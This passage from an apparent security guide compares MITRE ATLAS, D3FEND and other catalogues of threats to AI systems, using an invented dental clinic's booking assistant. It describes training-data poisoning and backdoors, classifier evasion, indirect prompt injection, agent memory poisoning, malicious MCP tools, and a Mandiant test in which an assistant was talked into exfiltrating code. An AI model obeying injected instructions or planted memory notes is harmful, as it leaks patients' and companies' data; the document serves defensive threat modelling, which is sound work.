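The two catalogues can also become inconsistent. Colter and colleagues said in 2024 that ATLAS would update whenever ATT&CK did. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but the July release of ATLAS still listed Defense Evasion as one tactic. Anyone who merges the two lists has to reconcile such differences by hand.

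Case studies show how techniques fit together in one attack, and some involve ordinary flaws. In the ShadowRay case, which Colter and colleagues summarise, attackers exploited Ray, software for running AI workloads across many machines. Its interface for submitting jobs did not check authorisation, and security scans omitted the problem because people disagreed over whether it was a flaw or a feature. Over seven months, the attackers stole sensitive information and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The estimated cost of the hijacked machines and computing time was almost $1 billion.

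### Four techniques, from training data to memory

Suppose the dental clinic adds three AI tools to its booking system. A model predicts which patients will miss their appointments, a filter sorts junk from incoming messages, and an assistant drafts replies to patients' emails and keeps notes for later conversations. Each tool is open to a different attack technique.

| Technique | What the attacker needs | What changes | How long the change lasts |
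|---|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | Influence over some of the training data | What the model has learned | Until the team retrains or replaces the model |
| Evasion of a classifier | A way to submit an input | Nothing in the system | The same input may work again |
| Indirect prompt injection | A way to place text that the model will read | The context of a request | Until that text leaves the context |
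| Agent context poisoning | A way to get text into the agent's memory or conversation | The context of later requests | Until someone removes the text or the conversation ends |

In a training data poisoning attack, someone could make hundreds of bookings under false names from one postcode and miss every appointment. After its next training run, the clinic's model would predict that patients from that postcode will miss their appointments, and the clinic might start double-booking them. The attacker would not need to break into the clinic's systems, because its training data comes from the public.

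ATLAS also describes ways to poison data remotely. Publishers often distribute large datasets as lists of web addresses that point to images or text on the original sites. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put altered material at the listed address. Attackers can also target labels, because many companies pay outside services to add them.

MITRE distinguishes several effects of poisoned training data. The model may get worse overall, acquire a bias or make errors on chosen targets. It may also contain a backdoor, which changes its behaviour only when a certain input appears. An ordinary accuracy test will probably miss a backdoor, because the test data is unlikely to contain the trigger. Deleting the poisoned records doesn't repair a model that has already learned from them.

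The most relevant mitigation here that Colter and colleagues explain is an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and other components in a product. If a public dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company can use the list to find which of its products are affected, but it can't use the list to detect poisoning that nobody has noticed.

**Evasion of a classifier.** An attacker who wants to get a fraudulent message past the clinic's filter can work in four steps:

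1. Send the filter many messages and record which ones it accepts.
2. Train a proxy on those results.
3. Alter the fraudulent message until the proxy accepts it.
4. Send the finished message to the clinic.

The method relies on the proxy and the real filter making similar mistakes. When they don't, the attacker has to try again. MITRE assigns this technique to predictive AI only, though the input need not be text. Attackers have other ways to attack cameras and sensors, such as patterns printed on T-shirts, and a deepfake may fool a facial recognition system.

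Telemetry logging, a mitigation that Intel promoted in the Secure AI project, records requests to the model. It might reveal the first step, because few honest senders submit thousands of slightly different messages. An attacker who uses a public model as the proxy can skip that step. The clinic would then have very little to detect and would have to make the filter itself harder to fool.

An attacker needs only an email address to attempt **indirect prompt injection**. A message to the clinic could ask about opening hours and also contain a hidden instruction for the assistant to add tomorrow's patient list to its reply. In a hypothetical case from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, a purchasing agent researching a supplier finds instructions in a web page's metadata, then downloads a file and runs an internal tool on it. Neither attack changes the model. Removing the injected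 text stops the injection but does not recall a reply the assistant has already sent.

Colter and colleagues explain three mitigations that suit this attack. Guidelines are controls placed between the user's input and the model to steer it towards the desired output. Guardrails limit and monitor the output, and model alignment trains the model to follow safety and content policies. Their claim that organisations can use guardrails to "ensure" that outputs stay within scope is too strong for prompt injection, for the reason David C gave. Limiting the assistant's access to the patient list would protect the clinic better.

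**Agent context poisoning.** Suppose the email asks the assistant to remember that its sender is a partner practice with permission to see the diary. The assistant saves this as a note. A week later the sender politely asks for Thursday's appointments, and the assistant finds the note and complies. ATLAS has separate sub-techniques for poisoning an agent's memory, which can carry over to new conversations, and poisoning a single conversation thread.

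The delay makes this attack hard to investigate. The request that causes the harm looks innocent, and the email that made it possible may no longer be in the logs. The telemetry that Colter and colleagues describe covers access to models and related files, so the clinic would also have to log changes to the assistant's memory. If it recorded the source of each note too, staff could find and delete everything from one sender.

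On 31 July 2026, MITRE added a related sub-technique called Modify Prompt Construction Logic. Some model files contain a template that assembles the prompt, alongside the numbers the model learned in training. An attacker can edit the template so that it inserts a hidden instruction into every request, then publish the altered file. Comparing the whole file with a trusted copy would reveal the change, but checking only the learned numbers would not.

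### What the maturity grades measure

Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique one of three maturity grades, based on the evidence that someone has used it:

- **Feasible** means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated** means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized** means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

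Cunningham and Dotter say that a filter on the website lets users prioritise emerging or mature threats by these grades. The grades are useful for this up to a point. A manager who doubts that anyone would poison training data can see that MITRE grades the technique as realized. Evading a classifier has the same grade.

But the grades do not measure likelihood. A single incident is enough for the top grade. To estimate how often an attack happens, a team would need to know how many systems were exposed to it, and over what period. The catalogue's 57 case studies can't supply those figures because they are a selection of notable attacks. The grades also leave out how many attempts an attack needed. A prompt injection tested on a realistic system could count as demonstrated whether it worked once in 200 tries or every time.

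A low grade from MITRE can mean only that nobody has documented a case, perhaps because the step leaves no trace or seems too trivial to report. It does not necessarily mean that the step is unlikely or difficult. For example, MITRE grades searching preprint repositories for information about a target as demonstrated, but searching journals and conference proceedings as only feasible, even though attackers can read journals too. It also grades discovering which family a model belongs to as only feasible, although the answer may be in the product's documentation.

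An attack's grade can also depend on which entry an analyst files it under. MITRE grades Training Data Poisoning as realized and Poison AI Model as only demonstrated, but its description of Poison AI Model includes training a model on poisoned data, so one incident could reasonably support either entry.

A team should therefore start with its own diagram and use the grades afterwards. If the clinic's assistant reads email from strangers and can open the diary, prompt injection belongs in the threat model whatever its grade.

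### The agent techniques and their contributors

MITRE added most of its techniques for agents in September 2025 or later. The release that month added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, and according to MITRE's notes, MITRE and Zenity developed the ones about agents together. Zenity also contributed to five more in the first update of 2026.

| Attacker's aim | Techniques | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what an agent can do | Discover AI Agent Configuration | September 2025 |
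| Find passwords and keys | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration; RAG Credential Harvesting | September 2025 |
| | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Early 2026 |
| Influence later behaviour | AI Agent Context Poisoning; Modify AI Agent Configuration | September 2025 |
| Mislead an agent as it works | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning; AI Agent Clickbait | Early 2026 |
| Take data out | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | September 2025 |
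| Destroy data | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Early 2026 |
| Hide in the traffic of an AI service | AI Service API | Early 2026 |

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the model. If one of those documents contains a password, an attacker may get it by asking the model the right question.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a test in which Mandiant found an internal assistant that managed a company's code. The testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant was able to copy sensitive internal code to the testers' repository. In ATLAS's terms, this is prompt injection followed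 by exfiltration through an agent's tool.

The assistant used only permissions it already had, so stricter login checks would not have stopped it. The company had approved all of GitHub, and the fairly ordinary control of approving only its own repositories might have stopped it. Zenity says that network monitoring, identity management and application security are "no longer sufficient on their own" for agents. That is fair, but in this case the existing control was also too broad.

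AI Agent Clickbait covers web pages designed to make a browsing agent click a link, copy code or visit another page. The instructions can be invisible to a person, for example in a page's metadata. The attack clearly resembles the malicious link, which ATT&CK has long covered, although Zenity says that this class of attack does not exist in traditional security models. The main difference is that software clicks the link, perhaps many times an hour and with nobody watching.

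The AI Service API technique came from real malware, SesameOp, which used OpenAI's Assistants interface to receive commands and return results. Many companies already send traffic to OpenAI, so the messages did not stand out. A company that does not need an AI service can block it, but one that depends on the service needs to know which of its programs normally connect to it.

Later additions deal with how agents get their tools. An entry from March 2026 covers attackers who tamper with a tool or publish a malicious one. MITRE grades it as realized and cites a poisoned MCP server that stole users' private data. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting tools to models. Thousands of MCP servers are publicly available, often without much vetting. Merely reading a malicious tool's description puts an agent at risk, because the description can contain instructions.

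Zenity has a commercial interest in the threats it helped to describe, and some of the companies in Secure AI also sell security products. These interests affect which attacks get written up first. They don't make the entries wrong, and people who work on agents every day are well placed to notice new attacks. But the large number of agent techniques is better evidence of where contributors have been looking than of where most attacks occur.

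### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without constant human supervision. Users extend it with packages called skills. In February 2026, VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found skills that were disguised as legitimate automation packages but contained backdoors and password-stealing software.

MITRE published an investigation of OpenClaw incidents the same month. Sundar (2026) outlines the method in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. The team matched the behaviour in each incident to ATLAS techniques and drew the sequence as an attack flow. It then looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. According to an unsigned reference page, *MITRE ATLAS*, the investigation identified seven new techniques. The page also mentions a software flaw, CVE-2026-25253, and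 a case study of exposed OpenClaw control interfaces. It is a secondary source and recommends checking its technique counts against MITRE's own site.

Sundar's announcement leaves the names of the chokepoints to the full report, but a simple example shows how the reasoning works. Here are three invented attacks on an agent:

- A user installs a malicious skill → the agent calls a tool → the tool sends out passwords.
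- The agent reads a web page with hidden instructions → the agent calls a tool → the tool sends out files.
- The attacker finds an exposed control page → the page displays a password → the attacker logs in to another service.

The first two attacks both pass through a tool call, so a control that refuses unexpected tool calls would stop them. That control is probably more worthwhile than separate defences against bad skills and bad web pages, though it would not stop the third attack. Drawing the flows is useful even with very few incidents, because it shows a defender which single control would block the most attack paths.

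Sundar's title uses the word *likeliest*, and a claim about the likeliest techniques needs more evidence. Suppose a technique appears in four out of four incidents. If attackers used it in only half of all attacks, there would still be about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of this result, so it is weak evidence that the technique is nearly universal. If the technique appeared in 20 out of 20 incidents, we could say with 95% confidence that attackers used it in more than 86% of attacks. Even this calculation assumes that the incidents are a random sample, whereas publicly known incidents over-represent attacks that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting.

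The incidents also involved only one product, OpenClaw. If its control page is easy to expose by mistake, exposed pages will recur in OpenClaw incidents and may be rare elsewhere. Other patterns may hold for all agents but reveal little about attackers. An agent acts through its tools, so almost any attack that makes an agent do something will include a tool call. A team could have found this chokepoint on its own data flow diagram before the first incident.

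## How does a catalogue of defences lead from an attack to a countermeasure?

D3FEND connects an attack to a defence when both act on the same kind of digital object. This works for many ordinary attacks, but in the autumn of 2026 D3FEND still returned no result for prompt injection. A team therefore has to find defences against it elsewhere, such as in ATLAS's own mitigations or a general catalogue of security controls.

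### A model of defences and what they act on

In computing, an ontology is a formal model of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. A plain list of defences might only name and define account locking. D3FEND also places it in a hierarchy of defences and relates it to user accounts, in a form that software can process. MITRE writes these statements in OWL 2 DL, a standard language that limits what can be expressed so that a program can always finish reasoning about them. MITRE's *D3FEND* (2023), a progress report, describes D3FEND as both a formal model and a knowledge base.

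D3FEND began as a beta release in June 2021. MITRE (2025) announced version 1.0 three and a half years later, after the model had tripled in size. The National Security Agency and two offices of the US Department of Defense pay for the work. Early releases mostly covered ways to detect attacks, and MITRE later added access control, industrial equipment and the hardening of source code.

MITRE says D3FEND's main goal is to standardise the vocabulary for describing what defensive technology does. For example, one supplier's "account protection" might lock an account after a suspicious login, while another's only records the login. A buyer who translates both into D3FEND's terms can see the difference, but not how well either product works.

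D3FEND groups its techniques under seven tactics, which here are the defender's aims.

| Tactic | What the defender does | At the dental clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Records the systems, people and data to protect | List every account the booking server accepts |
| Harden | Makes an attack more difficult in advance | Require a second login factor |
| Detect | Looks for signs of an attack | Flag a receptionist's login at 3 a.m. |
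| Isolate | Puts barriers between parts of the system | Separate the booking server from the payroll computer |
| Deceive | Gives attackers something false to find | Plant a fake password and watch for its use |
| Evict | Removes an attacker's access | Lock a stolen account |
| Restore | Returns the system to working order | Give the receptionist a working account again |

99helpers' *MITRE D3FEND Framework*, an anonymous reference page, says the tactics have an implicit order because a defender can't evict an attacker without detecting them. That is usually true, but a company that revokes all its keys every morning evicts intruders it never detected.

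### One ordinary attack, step by step

Account Access Removal (T1531) is an ATT&CK technique in which an attacker shuts legitimate users out of their accounts. Suppose someone has stolen an administrator's password at the clinic and uses it to change the receptionist's password. MITRE's *D3FEND*, a reference copy of the ontology from March 2023, contains the statements needed to get from this attack to a defence:

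1. Account Access Removal *modifies* some User Account.
2. User Account is a digital artifact, D3FEND's term for an information-bearing object that is part of a computer system or encoded for use with one.
3. Account Locking *disables* some User Account. It is a form of credential eviction, so it falls under Evict.

In logical notation, the two relations are:

AccountAccessRemoval ⊑ ∃modifies.UserAccount

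AccountLocking ⊑ ∃disables.UserAccount

The first line means that every case of Account Access Removal modifies at least one user account, and the second means that every case of Account Locking disables at least one. Both lines contain UserAccount, so a query for shared artifacts returns Account Locking as a candidate defence. MITRE's *D3FEND Ontology Resources* offers the results of such queries as separate files, and users can also load the ontology into a graph database and run the queries themselves.

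The hierarchy of artifacts adds candidate defences. A cloud user account is a kind of user account, so a defence that works on user accounts in general is also a candidate when the attack involves a cloud account.

### What the link leaves open

The two lines can refer to different accounts. At the clinic, locking the administrator's stolen account would cut off the attacker, but locking the receptionist's account would keep her out of it, which is what the attacker wanted. The query returns Account Locking without specifying which account to lock, so someone at the clinic has to decide.

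The link also doesn't include a success rate or cost, or establish that the clinic's software can lock accounts. Some relations in D3FEND begin with "may". For instance, one sub-technique of Event Triggered Execution, in which an attacker's code runs when a chosen event occurs, *may modify* an executable file. "May" marks this as possible but doesn't give a probability. A team has to measure for itself whether a defence fails once in a thousand attempts or every other time.

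A missing link is weak evidence too. OWL treats an unstated relation as unknown, not false. If a query returns nothing, D3FEND has no chain of statements from the attack to a defence, but a good defence may still exist.

### The diagramming tool

MITRE also offers a drawing tool called D3FEND CAD, short for Cyber Attack-Defense. The user drags boxes onto a canvas, gives each one a class from the ontology and joins them with labelled arrows. Right-clicking a box shows related attacks, defences and weaknesses. In the clinic example, a User Account box would lead to Account Locking by the same reasoning as above.

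MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* lists the features added to the tool since its release in December 2024. The tool can import threat reports in STIX 2.1, a standard exchange format, and the results of exercises run with Caldera. It also highlights arrows whose relation the ontology doesn't define, which is useful for reviewing a colleague's diagram. Since April 2025, users have been able to attach their own estimates of likelihood and impact to an attack and see it plotted on a risk matrix.

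The suggestions depend on choosing the right class for each box. If the clinic's team labels a box "email assistant" but gives it the class Application, the team will get defences for ordinary applications, because the label has no effect on the inference.

### How AI attacks entered D3FEND

MITRE brought ATLAS into D3FEND over the course of about seven months.

| Date | Release | Change relevant to ATLAS |
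|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | Ontology 1.3.0 | Import of ATLAS 5.1.1 |
| 31 March 2026 | Ontology 1.4.0 | Build software handles ATLAS techniques in the same way as those from several other catalogues |
| 31 July 2026 | Ontology 1.5.0 | Update to ATLAS 2026.06 |
| 31 July 2026 | Website 0.24.0 | Matrix, search, inference and detail pages for ATLAS |
| 31 August 2026 | Ontology 1.6.0 | None listed |

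Importing attacks into D3FEND adds their names, identifiers and definitions. Someone then has to state which artifacts each technique acts on before the inference can produce any countermeasures.

MITRE's recent work on spacecraft is an example of this second stage. D3FEND also imports SPARTA, a catalogue of attacks on space systems. In March 2026, MITRE added artifacts for satellite navigation, created a relation called *jams* and used it to map the Jamming technique. More mappings for space followed in July and August. MITRE also mapped industrial techniques numbered T0800 to T0895. The change log lists no artifact mappings for ATLAS and contains no explanation for the order of work. Perhaps D3FEND's military funders influenced it.

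D3FEND 1.6.0 came out six weeks before ATT&CK version 20, so it also can't include ATT&CK's new techniques for prompt injection. A team that uses this release with the current ATT&CK matrix will find identifiers that aren't in D3FEND.

### What D3FEND returns for prompt injection

D3FEND's mapping for prompt injection is empty. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, the D3FEND page for that ATLAS technique, gives a definition, followed by a notice that the technique has no artifacts yet and an invitation to contribute some. MITRE's *Indirect*, which covers injection through a document or web page, still carried the same notice in late October 2026. The pages for direct injection and triggered injection also carry it. In triggered injection, a user's action or another event activates a prompt that the attacker has already planted.

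MITRE has not linked prompt injection to an artifact. Since January 2022, the website has displayed a technique's artifacts even when no defence acts on them, so any artifact linked to prompt injection would appear on the page.

Nineteen ATLAS entries had this empty result, and they cover most of the subjects that distinguish ATLAS from ATT&CK.

| Subject | Entries with no artifact |
|---|---|
| Prompts and their results | LLM Prompt Injection and its direct, indirect and triggered forms; LLM Prompt Crafting; LLM Data Leakage |
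| Training data | Poison Training Data; Publish Poisoned Datasets; Erode Dataset Integrity; supply chain compromise through data |
| Models | Poison AI Model; Publish Poisoned Models; supply chain compromise through a model; Discover AI Model Ontology |
| Agent tools | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning; Poisoned AI Agent Tool |
| Models and data as files | AI Artifacts (files that carry malware); AI Artifact Collection; Discover AI Artifacts |

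These are only about a ninth of ATLAS's entries and not a random sample. Other entries, especially those that resemble ordinary attacks, may have links, so the total number of linked ATLAS techniques is uncertain. Anyone who needs the total can download the ontology and count the identifiers that begin with "AML" and have a relation to an artifact.

D3FEND also appears to lack the necessary artifacts. On a preview version of the website, MITRE lists several hundred kinds, including barcode scanners, satellite transponders and Windows registry keys, but no AI models, prompts, training datasets or agent memories. The list is probably slightly out of date, because it still contains the term "Telecommand", which MITRE replaced in version 1.6.0, but the notes for that version mention no AI artifacts either.

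MITRE's *Digital Artifact* defines a digital artifact broadly enough to include all four. A prompt, for example, is information encoded for use with a computer. The term is easy to confuse with "AI artifacts", which ATLAS uses for models, datasets and related records. An attack on an AI artifact in ATLAS can therefore have no corresponding digital artifact in D3FEND.

Some empty results occur because nobody has linked the attack to an artifact that D3FEND already has. MITRE's *AI Artifacts* describes model and data files that contain malicious commands. Python's pickle format, for example, can run a command when a program loads the file. MITRE could now link this attack to D3FEND's Deserialization Function artifact, which covers code that turns stored data back into program objects. Similarly, MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers documents that an attacker places where an agent's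 tools will find them, and D3FEND has a Document File artifact. Much of the vocabulary for these two attacks already exists, but prompt injection needs a new artifact for the prompt before it can be linked.

### Filling the gap locally

A team doesn't have to wait for MITRE. OWL lets users extend D3FEND with local knowledge, which MITRE gives as one reason for choosing the language. The clinic could add two statements of its own:

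- Assistant Memory is a kind of Database Record.
- AI Agent Context Poisoning modifies some Assistant Memory.

A query could then return defences that act on database records. Some might be useful, such as restoring an earlier copy after someone plants a false note. Encrypting the records would do little, because in this attack the assistant writes the false note itself, with its normal access. The extension gives the team candidate defences to review, but their quality depends on whether memory resembles a database record in the ways that matter.

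A simpler method is to leave the model unanalysed and look at the steps before and after it. In the earlier example, a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to add tomorrow's patient list to the reply.

| Step in the attack | Nearest D3FEND artifact |
|---|---|
| The email arrives | Email |
| The model reads the hidden instruction | None |
| The assistant looks up the patient list | Database Query |
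| The assistant sends its reply | Outbound Internet Mail Traffic |

Three of the four steps involve ordinary objects, so the team can look for defences there. It might restrict the assistant's database queries or inspect outgoing mail for lists of names. The injection may still succeed, but the patient list is less likely to leave the clinic. This approach is weaker when the harm lies in the text the model produces. If the hidden instruction makes the assistant give a patient false advice about medication, the database query and the outgoing email may both look normal.

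### ATLAS's own mitigations

ATLAS links mitigations directly to techniques. An analyst who judges that a measure helps against an attack records the link, and no artifact has to exist first. This is why ATLAS can offer defences for prompt injection but D3FEND can't, even though MITRE maintains both.

PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data from May 2026, lists AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) as a mitigation for prompt injection. Logging is also one of the two mitigations that PromptRiskDB's *Direct* lists for direct injection. Logs help staff notice an attack and work out what happened, but they don't prevent one. The Secure AI project's guidelines, guardrails and model alignment also suit the attack.

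The direct link gives a team less detail than D3FEND, where the artifact shows what part of the system a defence acts on. With a general ATLAS mitigation such as "guardrails", the team still has to decide where to put them and what they should block. At the clinic, a filter on the assistant's replies might catch a list of patients, but a filter on incoming email would have to recognise the hidden instruction.

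The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) introduces the ATLAS Knowledge Graph, which lets users explore and query the catalogue. MITRE also plans an AI agent that will draw on the graph. These tools should make mitigations easier to find, but they don't add evidence that a mitigation works.

### From AI threats to general security controls

MITRE's SAFE-AI report instead maps ATLAS threats to the controls in NIST SP 800-53, the US standards institute's catalogue of security controls for information systems. A control is a requirement such as least privilege (AC-6), which means giving each user or program only the access it needs.

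This route suits US federal agencies and other organisations that already use SP 800-53. They often have someone responsible for each control and auditors who check it, so a team can add an AI threat to that work without setting up a separate process. However, the controls are broad. Least privilege is good advice for an email assistant, but the team still has to decide which tools and records the assistant needs.

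A team can also reach D3FEND indirectly, through SP 800-53. MITRE's *Mappings* has tables that match D3FEND techniques to the controls in SP 800-53, to a related list from the US Defense Department and to ATT&CK's mitigations, but it has no table for ATLAS. A team could use SAFE-AI to find a control for an ATLAS threat, then use MITRE's table to find a D3FEND technique for that control. Neither step requires an artifact for the prompt.

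Each step loses some precision, because a control can be relevant to a threat for one reason and to a D3FEND technique for another. For example, MITRE's *ATT&CK Mitigations to D3FEND Technique Mappings* matches Active Directory Configuration, a mitigation for Microsoft's system of company accounts, to three techniques: Domain Trust Policy, Authentication Cache Invalidation and User Account Permissions. MITRE comments that the mitigation's scope is broad. A team that followed the mapping without reading the entries could easily choose a technique unrelated to its problem.

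Such tables can also have gaps and go out of date. MITRE treats user training as outside D3FEND's scope, so the table gives no countermeasure for that mitigation, although training may be a sensible response to phishing. The entry for developer guidance still lists source code hardening as planned for a future release, although MITRE added those techniques in December 2024.

### One email by three routes

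The clinic's email with the hidden instruction is a case of indirect prompt injection. The three routes give different answers.

| Route | Basis for the link | Answer | Possible use at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3FEND | A shared digital artifact | None | Examine the email, database and outgoing mail separately |
| ATLAS mitigations | An analyst's judgement about the attack | AI Telemetry Logging; guardrails, guidelines and model alignment also suit | Record what the assistant reads and does, and filter its replies |
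| SAFE-AI | A match between the threat and existing controls | SP 800-53 controls, plausibly least privilege (AC-6) and information flow enforcement (AC-4) | Remove access to the patient list, and block replies that contain patient data |

The two controls in the last row illustrate the kind of answer that SP 800-53 can give and are not SAFE-AI's published selection.

For this attack, D3FEND's method is the most rigorous, but the answer it gives is the least useful. ATLAS is the quickest place to find measures aimed at the model, but the clinic should probably begin with least privilege. If the assistant has no access to the patient list, a hidden instruction can't make it retrieve the list, and a tester can check that restriction with ordinary methods.

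The choice is harder if the assistant needs the diary to answer patients' questions. The clinic could give it access to only the appointments of the patient who wrote the email, provided that ordinary code identifies the patient and enforces the limit. The team would still want the logs and the reply filter, because a stranger who gets into a patient's email account could ask for that patient's appointments without injecting anything.

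## Which threats to AI systems do the three catalogues leave out?

The three catalogues describe what attackers do and how defenders respond, so they have no natural place for harm that an AI system causes when nobody is attacking it. They also contain little on behaviour that varies between runs, weaknesses in a system's design, and some attacks known mainly from research papers. Several studies have tried to measure these gaps, but they are more useful for finding missing threats than for judging how large the gaps are.

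### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It scores sixteen frameworks on how well they cover threats to multi-agent systems, in which several agents exchange messages, share memory and give each other tasks. The sixteen include ATLAS but not ATT&CK or D3FEND. Many of the others are government guidance, some of which deals more with governance than with attacks.

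The list of threats came mostly from a generative AI model:

1. The team wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters.
2. A model searched the description for threats. The prompts required it to explain why each threat differed from the known risks of a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates.
3. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the candidates, and the team revised or removed some of them.
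4. The team organised the threats into 193 items in nine categories.
5. Each framework received a score for every item: 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation.

One of the threats is that an approval screen can hide what a person is approving. For example, an agent asks a person to approve "Update customer record" without showing that this will directly change the live database. In a multi-agent system, the same click can also lead a second agent to call a payment service and a third to edit financial records, so the person approves the whole chain after seeing only its first step.

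Nguyen and colleagues define coverage as the share of items on which a framework scored 2 or 3.

| Framework | Scored 2 or 3 | Scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| The US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services staff | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

ATLAS had the highest average of any framework for attacks that exploit trust between agents and for attacks on workflows, and tied for the highest on injection. It did worse on threats that arise while a system is running.

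Non-determinism had the lowest average score of the nine categories across all sixteen frameworks, at 1.231. The scale starts at 1, so on average the frameworks gave even indirect guidance for at most 23% of the category's items. Two of the items scored 1 in every framework. They concern hierarchical task networks, which break a goal into smaller tasks, and Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible sequences of actions partly at random. These two items matter only to teams whose agents use one of these planning methods, both of which can produce different plans for the same goal.

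This result is plausible, and for ATLAS it follows from the design. ATLAS lists attackers' techniques, and variation is a property of the system under attack, so an entry for "the model answers differently each time" would not fit under any tactic. A team that uses ATLAS has to make its own record of variation beside each threat it affects. The best score for non-determinism, 1.68, went to the Defense Department's toolkit, which requires monitoring tools.

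### How far to trust the scores

The 52.8% for ATLAS is much less precise than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues scored the spring 2025 release, and MITRE added most of its techniques for agents in September 2025 or later. They compared that older release with an OWASP list dated 2026, so OWASP's lead may partly be due to its list being newer.

The figure also depends on counting indirect guidance as coverage. If only direct mitigations count, ATLAS covers 19 of the 193 items and OWASP covers 28. The categories also differ in size, with seven items for injection and 34 each for non-determinism and data leakage. A framework with excellent guidance on every form of injection and nothing else would score 3.6%, even though injection is probably the first attack a team with an email assistant should consider.

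The items came from prompts for threats that single-model guidance does not address, so frameworks written for single models were likely to score badly. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the items are plausible attacks, not necessarily confirmed flaws in any product. They mention no second rater or measure of agreement in their account of the scoring, though two careful people could easily disagree about whether general advice on access control is "indirect coverage" of a threat to an agent's memory.

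At least one of the headline findings is wrong. According to the abstract, no framework covers a majority of any category. But ATLAS averaged 2.14 on the seven injection items, so it must have covered at least four of them. A covered item scores 2 or 3 and an uncovered item scores 1, so a framework that covered only three of the seven could average at most 1.86.

The items are still useful as prompts for a design review. A team could use the approval screen example to check what its own screens leave out, without looking at the percentages.

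Gaps in ATLAS can also spread to documents based on it. The US Defense Department's 2025 guide to AI cybersecurity risk matches threats derived from ATLAS to CNSSI 1253, a list of security controls for US national security systems. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no control on that list applies to prompt injection from web pages. That is an overstatement, because the list includes least privilege, which limits what an agent can do after an injection. But a reader who looks for the threat by name may well miss that control.

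### Attacks that researchers know and ATLAS lacked

A smaller comparison gives firmer results because it names the missing attacks. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts known attacks on AI into eleven types by technical method and checks each type against ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2. NIST AI 100-2 is the US standards institute's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. Five attacks had no entry in ATLAS, and code injection had none in NIST's taxonomy.

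| Attack | What the attacker does | ATLAS, mid-2025 | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Works out an unknown fact about a person in the training data | None | Reconstruction |
| Property inference | Works out a fact about the training data as a whole | None | Property inference |
| Prompt stealing | Reconstructs a prompt from the output it produced | None | Data extraction |
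| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further to remove its safeguards | None | None |
| Rowhammer | Disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours, to read or change a model | None | Model extraction |
| Code injection | Hides commands in a model file or similar object | Two sub-techniques | None |

When a threat has no entry of its own, an analyst can sometimes use the identifier of a broader entry. Kiribuchi and colleagues match the whole family of attacks on training data to ATLAS's technique for taking data out through a model's interface, so an analyst could file attribute inference or property inference there and lose only some detail. Adversarial fine-tuning is a more serious omission, because it was in neither scheme and anyone who can download a model's weights can attempt it.

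MITRE has added dozens of techniques since mid-2025. The additions it has publicised mostly concern agents and their tools or memory, and none of them covers any of the five attacks. A team can confirm this for the release it uses by searching MITRE's data file for identifiers as well as names, because MITRE has changed "ML" to "AI" in its titles. For example, "Poison ML Model" is now "Poison AI Model".

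The importance of each gap depends on the organisation. Rowhammer usually requires the attacker to run code on the same physical machine as the model, so a company that rents its model leaves most of that risk to the provider. Attribute inference matters more to a dental clinic that trains a model on its own patients' records, and the clinic can't pass that risk to anyone else.

### Ninety-three threats and where they came from

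In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) searched a wider range of sources for threats missing from ATLAS. They collected 93 threats, of which 26 came from ATLAS's own case studies, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports about AI systems causing harm) and 55 from research papers. Language-model agents, the "multi-agent" part of the title, did much of the collecting.

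The literature search began with 14 well-known papers on machine-learning security. A model then wrote a search query containing established terms such as "model inversion" and "adversarial example". The query returned 4,820 articles. Foundjem and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of them and give a margin of error of 7.5% at 99% confidence. That margin is suitable for estimating what share of articles discuss poisoning, for example, but a search for unknown threats also has to find rare ones. If only five of the 4,820 articles mentioned a threat, the sample would have about a 73% chance of missing all five.

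The selection of incidents is a larger problem. The team searched the database for the word "attack" and got 254 results. It kept the 18 that involved tactics or techniques already in ATLAS or ATT&CK, then removed duplicates, which left 12. This method can find new examples of known techniques, but it discards any incident that fits neither catalogue. It also misses most accidents, since few people describe an accident as an attack.

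Some incidents fit the catalogues only when interpreted loosely. Tek Fog was an application reportedly used in India to spread political propaganda and hijack social media trends. Foundjem and colleagues thought it might have used a language model such as GPT-2, so they assigned it an ATLAS technique for preparing attacks on other models. This classification leaves out the main harm, which was to public debate.

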